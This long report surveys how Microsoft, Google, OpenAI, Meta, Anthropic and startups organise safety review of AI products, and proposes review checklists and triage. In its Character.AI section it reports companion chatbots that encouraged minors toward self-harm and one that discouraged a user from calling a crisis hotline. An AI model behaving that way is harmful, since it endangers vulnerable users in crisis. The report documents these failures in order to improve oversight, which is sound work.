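Microsoft kept the central office, which wrote the rules, but closed a second unit that worked more closely with product designers. This ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, who helped product teams turn the company's principles into design changes. The newsletter *Platformer* reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had cut the team to about seven people the previous October and had now closed it. At the time, Microsoft was hurrying OpenAI's models into its own products.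 The champions, who have some training, may have filled part of the gap, but they are a poor substitute for full-time philosophers or designers.

### The board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. In October 2023, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in another product (Futurum Group, *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, 2023). In principle, a joint board is harder to ignore than an internal one because an executive who wants to launch quickly has to persuade people at another company, but here both companies stood to make money from the launch.

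The board also had to learn of a launch in time to review it. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing in India before the board evaluated it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath in the same case that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. If Murati's account of this private exchange is accurate, the chief executive could try to get a model past the board by misreporting what the lawyers had said.

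The joint board's present status is uncertain. Microsoft's 2026 framework sets out who approves frontier models and does not mention it.

### Google and Google DeepMind

Google reviews models and applications separately. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through Google's general launch system, central risk reviews by experts, and additional forums for particular kinds of application, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). This division fits the separate schedules on which models and applications are developed, but it also means that the people who approved a model may not help review a feature like check-ins.

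The model forum can evidently withhold approval. For applications, Google writes that experts confirm whether a launch meets its standards, but it doesn't explain what happens when they disagree with the product team. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) also gives little information about the experts' disciplines. Google has content policies on child safety and medical information, and Richardson and King, who introduced the report, head Trust & Safety at Google and Responsibility at Google DeepMind. These details don't show whether any of the forums includes a psychologist or a sociologist.

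Regional expertise seems to affect the schedule. Google expands models and products from country to country in phases to allow time to consider safety in different languages and regions. This is a more practical use of regional experts than asking one of them to approve many countries at once.

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, and for several years a central Responsible Innovation team checked projects against them. *WIRED* reported in early 2024 that Google had split up the team and moved most of its members to Trust & Safety, which deals with abuse of the company's products. The work continued in a department with more staff and closer ties to products, but it no longer had a separate head whose main job was to apply the principles.

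The names of the senior councils have changed as well. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which judged projects against the AI Principles, and an AGI Safety Council, which advised on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). The 2026 report lists neither among its governance forums. It does list an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. This council advises on long-term matters, so a dispute about a notification due within days would not go there.

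### OpenAI

OpenAI publishes much more about how it reviews models for catastrophic risks than about how lawyers or social scientists review its products. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets new laws in California and Europe. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so check-ins could make a hundred thousand people a little lonelier without coming near either threshold.

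Psychologists and political scientists would have the most to contribute on manipulation, the category where OpenAI has made the least progress. The company describes its approach there as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Lawyers have a firmer position, since the legal department oversees changes to the framework, and legal and compliance staff continually review whether the company is following it. OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts, but the framework does not require it to.

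Two AI researchers sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee: its chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. They are well placed to question a cybersecurity test, but a sociologist raising a concern about loneliness would have to give them more background.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. In 2024 it disbanded the AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. NeuronFeed reports that Campbell, who left when her team closed, testified that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization" over time. In September 2025 *TechCrunch* reported that OpenAI was moving its Model Behavior team, about 14 people who shaped how the models talk to users, into the larger group that refines models after their initial training.

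In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). This is embedding on a large scale. Safety staff who work with researchers can examine a model while it is still in training, when changing it is easier. But one executive is now responsible for both the pace of research and the people who may want to slow it down.

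The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both accounts could be partly true if the same people do the same work under a different manager.

Written frameworks can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's May framework gives the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness the right to propose changes to it. By mid-August, the Head of Safety Systems was leaving, and newspapers disagreed about whether the Head of Preparedness still had a team. Someone checking a review at OpenAI or any of these companies should ask who currently holds each post and whom that person reports to.

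No arrangement protects a reviewer whom the company is willing to dismiss. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing several safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The researchers said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because colleagues who do not know the details will draw their own conclusions.

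### Meta

Meta went furthest in replacing central teams with staff inside product groups. In September 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who advised product teams on possible harms. In November 2023 *The Information* reported that Meta had also broken up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure.

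Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the dispersed team's members would continue to support such work across the company. Dispersing the team could have brought them closer to decisions. A fairness specialist on the generative AI team can see a model months before a central reviewer would. But she has lost a manager whose job was to defend fairness work, and her new manager can reassign her when a launch is late. Nobody outside Meta can easily check whether the change helped or hurt their work, because a dispersed team publishes no annual report and has no head to question.

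Under Meta's framework for catastrophic risks, published in February 2025, a leadership team makes the decision on a frontier model, with reviewers from several disciplines involved "as needed". For ordinary product changes, Meta has been automating much of its risk review.

### Anthropic

Anthropic divides the work between several units. Its Safeguards team writes the rules for using the Claude chatbot, tests each new model before release and looks for misuse afterwards. In August 2025 Anthropic said the team brought together people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team consults outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health. A crisis-support organisation, for instance, helped it decide how Claude should respond to users who mention self-harm.

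The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI and how it affects them. In 2025 it helped produce a study of people who turn to Claude for emotional support, which is the kind of evidence the check-ins psychologist lacks. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, along with the company's economists and the red team that tests for severe dangers. A co-founder leads the institute, which may give its researchers a stronger voice. But the institute's mission includes public research, which may leave the team less time to argue with a product manager about a notification.

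A separate policy department deals mainly with governments. Its members know a great deal about law and politics, but a department with "policy" in its name does not necessarily review products. At Anthropic, most of the staff who apply policy to the product work in Safeguards.

### The five companies compared

A dash marks a point that the documents and news reports described above do not make public.

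| Company | Main arrangement | Disciplines named | What triggers review | Block or advise | Who hears an appeal | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Central office with champions in product groups | Policy, law, engineering, security; clinicians for a health product | Generative AI launches; three kinds of sensitive use | Mostly guidance, though the company has refused some uses | — | Central office survived; ethics and society team closed in 2023 |
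| Google | Launch forum for models; central reviews and forums for applications | Trust and safety; others — | Model and application launches | Forum approves models; applications — | — | Responsible Innovation team split up by 2024 |
| OpenAI | Safety staff inside research; advisory group of leaders | Technical safety, law, compliance; social science — | Frontier models; ordinary features — | Advise; leadership decides | Board committee oversees decisions on severe risks; otherwise — | Two teams disbanded in 2024; safety merged with research in 2026 |
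| Meta | Specialists spread across product and infrastructure groups | — | Frontier models; automated checks for many product changes | Leadership decides on frontier models; otherwise — | — | Central teams broken up in 2022 and 2023 |
| Anthropic | Safeguards team, with separate research and policy units | Policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence; social science in research | Each new model; features — | — | — | Societal Impacts moved into an institute in 2026 |

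The appeal column has the fewest entries. If the psychologist loses the argument over check-ins, she needs to know whom to appeal to and whether that person can decide before Thursday. A company could have a good internal procedure that it has never published, so an outsider should ask to see one before assuming none exists.

The last column is hard to read as a simple record of success or failure, because dissolving a unit can destroy its work or move it closer to the product, and a unit can survive for years without changing anything. What happened to a unit's staff is more informative than whether the unit kept its name. Microsoft's ethics and society team lost about three-quarters of its people before it closed, which is hard to describe as moving its work closer to the product.

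### What the published counts measure

Microsoft says that from July 2025 to June 2026 it carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, about 48 a week, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, about nine a week. Its sensitive-uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in those 12 months.

Microsoft, however, variously describes the 2,500 as reviews it conducted, releases it assessed, and cases that teams submitted for guidance. These could involve quite different amounts of work. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and a computer system then sends them the requirements that apply. In a count of submissions, a ten-minute session with that system is one case, as is a ten-week review by a panel of clinicians.

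The figures also leave out the number of launches that nobody submitted for review, so a rise from one year to the next could mean that Microsoft reviewed a larger share of its products or that it made more of them. The two totals may overlap, since a product such as Copilot Health could be counted in both.

Microsoft says that more than 30 per cent of the 450 sensitive uses involved agents or similar autonomous systems, and nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of the custom systems were for healthcare and life sciences. This suggests that the office is looking at consequential uses. But Microsoft breaks the uses down by technology and customer, so the figures don't show how many products it changed, delayed or refused.

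*WIRED* reported that Google's Responsible Innovation team had reviewed more than 500 projects in 2023, just before Google split it up. Google's 2026 report has no comparable count of launch reviews. In 2025, one of Google's red teams completed more than 350 testing exercises, and Microsoft's red team carried out more than 100 operations. Neither company defines these terms precisely enough to compare the two counts.

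Staff numbers are scarcer. Microsoft said in 2024 that more than 400 people were working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. The total includes people who build tools, write policy and do research as well as those who review launches, and it does not show how many are lawyers, psychologists or sociologists.

A company could make its figures far more informative by also recording when a reviewer first saw the product and what the team changed as a result. Currently, a check-in would add one to the annual total whether the psychologist got the team to rebuild the store of notes or only spent ten minutes with them on the Wednesday before launch.

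## How startups review safety without a dedicated team

A ten-person startup cannot copy any of these arrangements. If it had built check-ins, it would have no psychologist to embed, no central office and no board of vice-presidents. Two founders would decide both what the product does and whether it is safe. Suppose they have $1.5 million and spend $150,000 a month. They then have ten months to find paying customers or new investors, and a three-month study of lonely users would take almost a third of that time.

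Small startups can also act quickly. A founder who agrees that the stored notes are a problem can ask an engineer to start rebuilding them the same afternoon. A company of a hundred people may have a lawyer and a few content moderators, but safety may still be a part-time duty for someone who is also working on a launch.

Building an AI model from scratch costs so much that many startups use open-source models or those of established developers, as Engine's *Startups and AI policy* explains. Founders who rent a model can change its instructions, filter its replies or limit who gets access, but otherwise they have to take it as it is.

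### What studies of startups found

The main studies of startups date from 2021 and 2022. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, twelve from startups and the rest from organizations such as listed companies and a city government. Nearly all worried about releasing a biased model, but none described an effective way to evaluate fairness. Most tested their models by hand on examples they had picked themselves. One pet-care startup could not afford to train several versions of a model and choose the best, as large companies do. Another interviewee's company found outside help too expensive.

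Employees at these companies generally had more power to make decisions than employees at large ones, but they lacked the time, money and expertise to find out which decisions they needed to make.

Several interviewees relied on the user to catch mistakes. An executive at a healthcare startup considered its model's blind spots low risk because a bad result might lead to a $300 procedure instead of a $50 to $60 one. Hopkins and Booth doubt that the patient would agree, and they cite research showing that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone. This safeguard is even weaker for a companion chatbot, which simulates a friend or partner, because no doctor checks the model's output before it reaches a distressed user.

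Careful testing can put a startup at a disadvantage with investors. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups. One said that outsiders wanted accuracy of at least 90 per cent, so his company might count an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three. Another used varied data to make his model more reliable and got lower scores than competitors with more uniform data. Many entrepreneurs described their internal work as more rigorous than their marketing, which is the reverse of the usual decoupling, where practice falls short of public claims. However, this finding rests only on the entrepreneurs' own accounts.

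Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, tried to find out whether startups' principles cost them anything. They contacted 3,790 AI startups in early 2021 and received 225 responses, a rate of 6 per cent. The main results cover 160 firms:

| What the startup reported | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Had a set of AI principles | 58% |
| Sought expert advice | 35% |
| Turned down business because of its principles | 23% |
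| Dropped training data because of them | 21% |
| Dismissed an employee because of them | 7% |

More than half of the firms with principles had suffered losses because of them in at least one of the last three ways. The survey did not measure how much money they lost. Startups that were proud of their ethics may also have been more willing to reply. The researchers adjusted for differences in age and location but could not adjust for this possible bias.

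Startups that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business over their principles. The larger company may have insisted on higher standards, or careful startups may find such partners more easily. Startups that had previously raised money were about as likely as others to take costly steps like this.

All this fieldwork predates ChatGPT. Two language-learning startups told Hopkins and Booth that they couldn't match Google Translate or afford to rent it, so they limited what their products did. A startup in 2026 can rent a far more capable model for very little and offer it to the public within weeks, but its ability to review products has grown much more slowly than its ability to build them.

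There is little recent evidence about startups in particular. Deng and colleagues conclude that startups find it harder than large companies to get support for responsible AI work, but the study they describe in most detail on this point is from 2021. Impink (2024), who worked on the survey, says startups still lack legal teams, experience with regulators, funding and training.

### Substitutes for a review team

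A startup that rents a model has to accept its supplier's usage rules. Anthropic's rules, for example, require companies to tell users of a consumer chatbot that they are talking to an AI. The supplier has its own reasons to enforce such rules. Impink notes that a startup's biased product can be a risk to its larger partner. The supplier can catch forbidden uses and filter out some of the worst replies, but it mostly sees the text that passes through its model, so it would not see a check-in appear on a locked screen in front of a relative.

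Business customers provide another check when they send a startup a questionnaire before buying. Deng and colleagues found recent reports of leading firms adding responsible AI criteria to their purchasing. They also describe teams that got more support for explaining their models once customers asked for it. A hospital may therefore ask harder questions than anyone at the startup would. Still, the founders answer the questions themselves, and buyers may look for the wrong evidence. One entrepreneur told Winecoff and Watkins that customers responded better to approval from the US Food and Drug Administration than to statistics. Customers can also push a startup to be less careful, and another entrepreneur's company had refused client requests it was uncomfortable with. A companion chatbot for the public doesn't face this check, because individual users don't send questionnaires.

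Part-time advisers can provide expertise that a startup lacks, for a few hours a month. Some of the startups in the Winecoff and Watkins study had scientists as advisers or directors, and one asked academics to validate its model independently. An adviser can spot a problem the founders would miss, if they chose someone with the relevant expertise. A professor of machine learning, for example, is unlikely to know how a lonely 14-year-old reads a message from a chatbot. Advisers paid in shares also have a financial interest in launching the product.

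Checklists are cheaper still. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) describes internal rules for small companies that make medical AI. A small company developed the rules with ethics, regulatory and academic partners, and was the main test case. A list like this can remind a founder to ask about consent or biased data, but it cannot include harms its writers did not foresee. People may also choose the easy items. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, which was not limited to startups, 42.6 per cent of respondents had taken training in responsible AI, while 25.4 per cent had audited a tool and only 14.2 per cent had done red teaming or similar testing.

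Some companies hire a safety specialist only after something goes wrong. That person has authority because of the crisis, but has to repair a product that people already use.

### Character.AI

Character.AI grew large before it had a dedicated safety team. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded it in November 2021 to let people chat with invented characters, most of them created by other users. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that by March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue. Shazeer said in an interview that year that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands.

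The company opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. It admitted users from the age of 13, filtered sexual content and displayed a reminder that the characters' words were made up. It trained its own models, so it was not bound by a model supplier's usage rules. In an October 2024 blog post, the company said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy within the previous six months. It therefore seems to have served teenagers for about a year and a half without anyone in either role, though other employees may have done some of the work.

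That same month, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. In its post, the company announced changes to the model for minors and a notice after an hour of use. It also described a recently added pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Soon afterwards, reporters at *Futurism* found many characters devoted to suicide (Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). Some had profiles claiming expertise in suicide prevention. One discouraged a reporter from calling a real hotline.

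A second lawsuit followed in December 2024. The company responded by introducing a new model that limited replies about self-harm and adding more reminders of time spent. Dataconomy (2024) reported that it was working with teen safety experts, more than two years after launch. Parental controls were still in development, and Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) noted that parents had no clear way to find out whether their children used the app.

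These measures may not have been enough. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that Kentucky's attorney general alleges the chatbots encouraged users to starve and cut themselves in 2025. In March of that year, one user emailed the help centre to report that a chatbot had told them to jump off a bridge. The circumstances of these chats remain unclear. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, but the company had added further restrictions by then.

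The largest change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day, and it also introduced age checks, Fortune (2025) reported. The decision affected about 10 per cent of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said regulators and others had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A psychologist could have raised that question in 2022, when the company would have lost far fewer users by acting on the answer.

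It is less certain that the founders would have listened. Shazeer had complained about the caution of large companies, and investors were rewarding growth. Both founders returned to Google in 2024, before the first lawsuit, so other people had to repair the product. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and had also struggled to make money, so weak review is at most part of the explanation. A coalition of 40 attorneys general called for protections for users in any sale of the business or its assets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

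### xAI, where money was not the problem

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion in a single funding round, so it could afford to hire psychologists. Yet *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of the policies of six platforms that offer romantic chatbots, found that xAI's Grok allowed users aged 13 and over and warned them of "sexual situations, violence, [and] crude humour". Grok's policies described no technical restrictions for minors beyond a basic way to report problems. Maoxiang, a Chinese platform in the same analysis, puts users it identifies as minors into a restricted mode that they cannot leave until they turn 18.

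*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to people at different stages of a crisis, using another AI model to grade the replies. Grok 4.3 and the companion apps were in the most harmful group. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the middle, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did substantially better. The test measured only replies, so it cannot show who reviewed Grok or what they recommended.

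xAI's published risk framework deals mainly with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and it is not clear from the company's public documents who reviews an ordinary feature. CNN reported in January 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Musk had resisted stricter limits on Grok and that several members of a small safety team had left. If so, xAI resembled a ten-person startup in one respect, that its founder could settle a safety question alone. More money would not change that.

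### A minimum for a company of ten

*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 16 active companion chatbot apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. The plan below illustrates the least that a ten-person company could do before releasing such an app.

| Who | Task | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Lists the launch-blocking findings before testing starts; signs the release decision | 4 |
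| Head of engineering | Checks the model supplier's rules; installs an age check and an off switch | 16 |
| Two engineers | Run long test conversations with simulated users and read the worst | 24 in total |
| Designer | Removes features that pressure users to keep chatting | 6 |
| Customer support lead | Sets up an inbox for reports of harm and a rota for answering it | 8 |
| Outside psychologist who treats adolescents | Reads 40 conversations; corrects the replies to users in crisis | 10 |
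| Outside lawyer | Checks the rules on minors, health data and companion chatbots | 6 |

The total is 74 hours. The company's own staff would spend 58 of them, about 7 per cent of the hours ten people work in a two-week sprint. The two outsiders would spend the other 16, which would cost $4,800 at $300 an hour. Such a company is unlikely to reach the thresholds in the California and EU rules for the most powerful models, but the lawyer would still have plenty to check, such as the law on companion chatbots that California passed in October 2025.

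The chief executive's list could be short. The launch stops if the chatbot continues a sexual conversation after a user says she is 14, encourages a user who is planning suicide, or discourages anyone from calling a crisis line. The first test is realistic. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, one user described a chatbot that carried on after being told the user was underage. Age checks have drawbacks too. Another user left a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared being hacked or identified.

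The engineers can have software play some of the users. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes an automated method that produced 1,674 dialogues between invented people and Replika, a popular companion app. People still have to judge the results. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts reviewed real conversations and weighed details such as the young person's maturity and intentions. An engineer in a hurry could easily miss those details, so the psychologist reads whole conversations rather than a table of scores.

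Seventy-four hours will not reveal whether users are lonelier after three months. The company could ask its first few hundred users about their friendships when they join and again three months later, which would take little staff time and not delay the launch. The plan also has the chief executive both write the list and decide whether the product has passed. She could email the list to the psychologist before testing begins, so that someone outside the company would know if she shortened it before launch.

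## Choosing what to review and when

The ten-person company has one product to review, but a company with a hundred product teams may launch dozens of changes in a week, most of which, like a faster search page, don't need a psychologist's review. The larger company therefore needs triage, which means sorting planned launches by risk so that only some receive a full review. It also has to review those few while their teams can still change them.

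### Registering and sorting launches

Triage starts with a register of planned launches. Each entry lists the owner, date, model, data and expected users. Ahlawat and colleagues found ethics teams compiling similar inventories of models, which recorded the datasets behind each one, the products that used it and the person responsible. Some teams built software to keep the inventory current. The check-ins team would add its entry in week one and list week five, when the A/B test starts, as the launch date.

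A register fails when teams leave launches off it, and they are tempted to because an entry can only bring them more work. Reviewers then hear about a feature from marketing or a complaint. They can find missing launches sooner by comparing the register each month with the engineers' record of what went live.

Next, the company sorts the entries, usually with a short questionnaire. The team states whether the feature stores new personal data, whether children can use it, whether it holds open-ended conversations, and whether the company could undo any harm by switching it off. If the answers raise no concerns, the team gets a standard list of requirements and carries on without a reviewer, an arrangement known as self-service. Other teams get an hour with a specialist or a full review.

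The people who fill in the questionnaire usually want to launch, so they may understate the risk. They could truthfully describe check-ins as "a morning notification" or as "software that infers users' moods from private conversations and writes to them about it", but only the second description would get a psychologist's attention. To check for this, a reviewer can re-score a random sample of entries rated low-risk without seeing the team's answers. If her scores are consistently higher, the questionnaire isn't working.

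Reviewers can also prioritize badly. Several people told Ahlawat and colleagues that they chose products with many users, easy fixes in small products, or whatever was a crisis at the time, partly to win support for their own team. That makes sense for a team that could lose its funding, but a notification that endangers a few hundred gay users abroad would rank low on all three criteria until it became a crisis. A list of completed reviews made up of flagship products and quick fixes is a sign that a team is choosing this way.

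### Reviewing the design

Late consultation leaves room only for small changes, so reviewers should see a risky feature while it is still a design. A psychologist can list her concerns in the first week, even though there is nothing to test yet. She might ask the team to delete notes about users' moods after a day and to hide message text on lock screens. Both requests are easy to meet before anyone has written the code.

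*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng et al., 2023) describes several ways of holding this conversation. One designer brought a deck of cards with a hundred questions about values and ethics to workshops with colleagues from different roles. A product manager went through the model's false alarms and missed cases in regular team meetings, and made sure engineers had specific guidance for each fairness requirement. Product teams at Meta spend an average of six to eight weeks, twice a year, planning privacy work into their schedules, according to the company's *Privacy progress update*.

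These meetings can be pleasant and achieve nothing. One designer recalled conversations about fairness that "stayed at a superficial level and went nowhere" because the team had never agreed what the word meant for its own users. The easiest way to check whether a meeting had an effect is to compare the design document before and after it. If nothing changed, the reviewer should be able to say whether the design was already good or she had no effect.

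### Checkpoints and mitigations

A checkpoint is a stage that a product cannot pass until a named person approves it. Checkpoints work better when the company ties them to audiences rather than dates, because dates change. Check-ins would need a checkpoint before employees try it on their own conversations, another before the A/B test and a third before the general launch.

The more established companies in the Ahlawat study had several checkpoints, and teams had to produce new documents when they launched to a different audience. Senior leaders read these documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Such processes were sometimes optional at first, and one interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part, but the processes later became compulsory with leadership's support.

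A review checkpoint can become a formality. Checking when approvals were signed is a good way to spot this. An approver who always signs within an hour probably isn't reading much, and an approval dated after the release is a worse sign.

At each checkpoint, the reviewer and the team agree which mitigations must come before launch and which can come after. A mitigation should come before launch if the harm could reach the earliest users and would be hard to undo. For check-ins, that includes consent to the notes, hidden text on locked screens and a safe reply to messages about suicide. Smoother wording in less common languages can wait. Each postponed item needs an owner, a deadline and an agreed consequence for missing it, such as switching the feature off.

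Without these, postponed items tend to stay postponed. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. A team can recognise the problem when an item moves from one release plan to the next with a new date each time. A team can also mark an unfinished mitigation as finished. Meta's *Privacy progress*, an earlier version of the company's privacy page, describes a check for this that is built into its engineers' software and compares what they built with what they agreed to in review.

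### Reopening a review

An approval applies only to the product as reviewed. For check-ins, it might cover only adults in three countries, one-line notes and the current model. If the company changes any of these, it should reopen the relevant part of the review. For instance, it would need to repeat the tests of replies if it switched to a cheaper model, and consult the regional expert again before adding a fourth country.

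Product teams may think of review as something they have already finished. When a designer in the 2023 Deng study scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already done that and gotten the answer. Gradual changes are harder to catch than a new model. A company might start by saving a one-line note, then a paragraph, and six months later whole conversations, though no single change seemed worth reporting. An approval that no longer matches the product is a clear sign that somebody should have reopened the review. Putting an expiry date on every approval would catch most of these cases, but it would also lead to some unnecessary reviews.

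### Piggybacking and reusable tools

All this is a lot of work for product teams, and a reviewer with little authority may not get them to do it. One solution is piggybacking, the 2023 Deng study's term for attaching fairness work to a procedure that people already have to follow. In one case, a data scientist had written checklists for spotting racial bias, and the company repeatedly refused to adopt them. But its privacy team already had a ten-question form that every team completed before launching an AI feature. The data scientist and a colleague got fairness questions added to that form. They didn't have to persuade anyone to answer the questions, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness.

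The same approach would work for check-ins. The privacy form could include the question "Will this feature contact users who have not asked it to?" and a security form, "Who else might see the message?"

However, the added questions have the same weaknesses as the form. If teams complete the privacy form in week seven, they also don't answer the ethics questions until week seven. A feature that collects no new data, such as a more affectionate tone of voice for the chatbot, may not need the form. Privacy lawyers also need to know whom to tell if a team reports on the form that lonely users may become dependent on the product.

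The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leadership to fund fairness work properly. Fairness and privacy can also conflict. Measuring racial bias is easiest with data on users' race, which a privacy reviewer may not want the company to hold. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed used language, region or postcode as a rough substitute for race.

Reusable measurement tools also save time. An ethics team builds a test for one product, checks that it is useful, and adds it to the systems all engineers use. One product manager planned to do this over five years with the work on 20 high-priority products, so that every team could benefit. With a shared set of 500 test conversations about suicide, the check-ins team could test its replies in week one and again whenever the model changed, without waiting for a psychologist.

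She would still have to write the conversations and decide what counts as a good reply. Engineers also respond to scores whether or not the scores mean much. One product manager in the 2023 Deng study rated models from 1 to 10 because engineers "just don't like low scores", while another admitted that such numbers were often an inaccurate proxy for the actual harm. When many teams rely on a test, somebody should occasionally check that products with high scores are in fact better.

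### A queue for reviews

The case for triage is partly arithmetic. The simplest formula for a queue is:

average time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of reviews the reviewers can complete in a week, and arrivals are the number of requests they receive in a week. The result is in weeks and includes both the wait and the review.

| Situation | Requests a week | Capacity a week | Average time in review |
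|---|---|---|---|
| Some slack | 4 | 5 | 1 week |
| Nearly full | 4.8 | 5 | 5 weeks |
| 60 per cent of requests go to self-service | 1.92 | 3 | About 0.9 weeks |

Requests rise by a fifth between the first two rows, and the time in review rises fivefold. Reviewers who are busy 96 per cent of the time have almost no spare time to catch up when they fall behind. If the check-ins team applied at the start of week one, it would get its answer, on average, at the end of week five, when the A/B test is already running. About one request in seven would take more than ten weeks.

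In the third row, 60 per cent of the 4.8 requests go to self-service. The rest are harder, so capacity falls from five reviews a week to three, assuming an easy review takes about half a day and a hard one about a day and two-thirds. The average time still drops to less than a week. But if the hard cases were harder than expected and capacity fell to 2.1 a week, the average time would be back above five weeks.

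Self-service also lets some risky launches through. About 150 requests a year would take this route, and if the questionnaire wrongly clears 2 per cent of them, three risky launches a year go unreviewed. Auditing a random tenth of the requests would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of the three, so auditors should concentrate on cases that narrowly qualified. Full review has safety risks too, since reviewers make mistakes and a five-week queue gives teams a good reason to avoid review.

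The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, that most reviews are short and a few very long, and that reviewers take one case at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a request and that capacity exceeds arrivals, because otherwise the queue grows without limit. Real launches bunch together before conferences and holidays, which makes waits longer. Waits also depend on how much reviews vary in length, and if every review took the same time, the five weeks would fall to 2.6. The figures are therefore a poor forecast for any real office, but the danger of running close to capacity doesn't depend on the exact figures.

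### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has gone a long way towards self-service. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, said the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team would complete a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but would still review some, such as those with new risks.

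Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and audited the results. But the documents showed it was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Meta's Irish headquarters would still make the decisions for users in the European Union.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", though he thought some automation could help. An anonymous former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny. In September 2025, EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* argued that risk assessment needs expertise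 from several disciplines and that AI cannot accurately judge risks that are partly social.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and a person handles anything the rules don't cover. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision that NPR described, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

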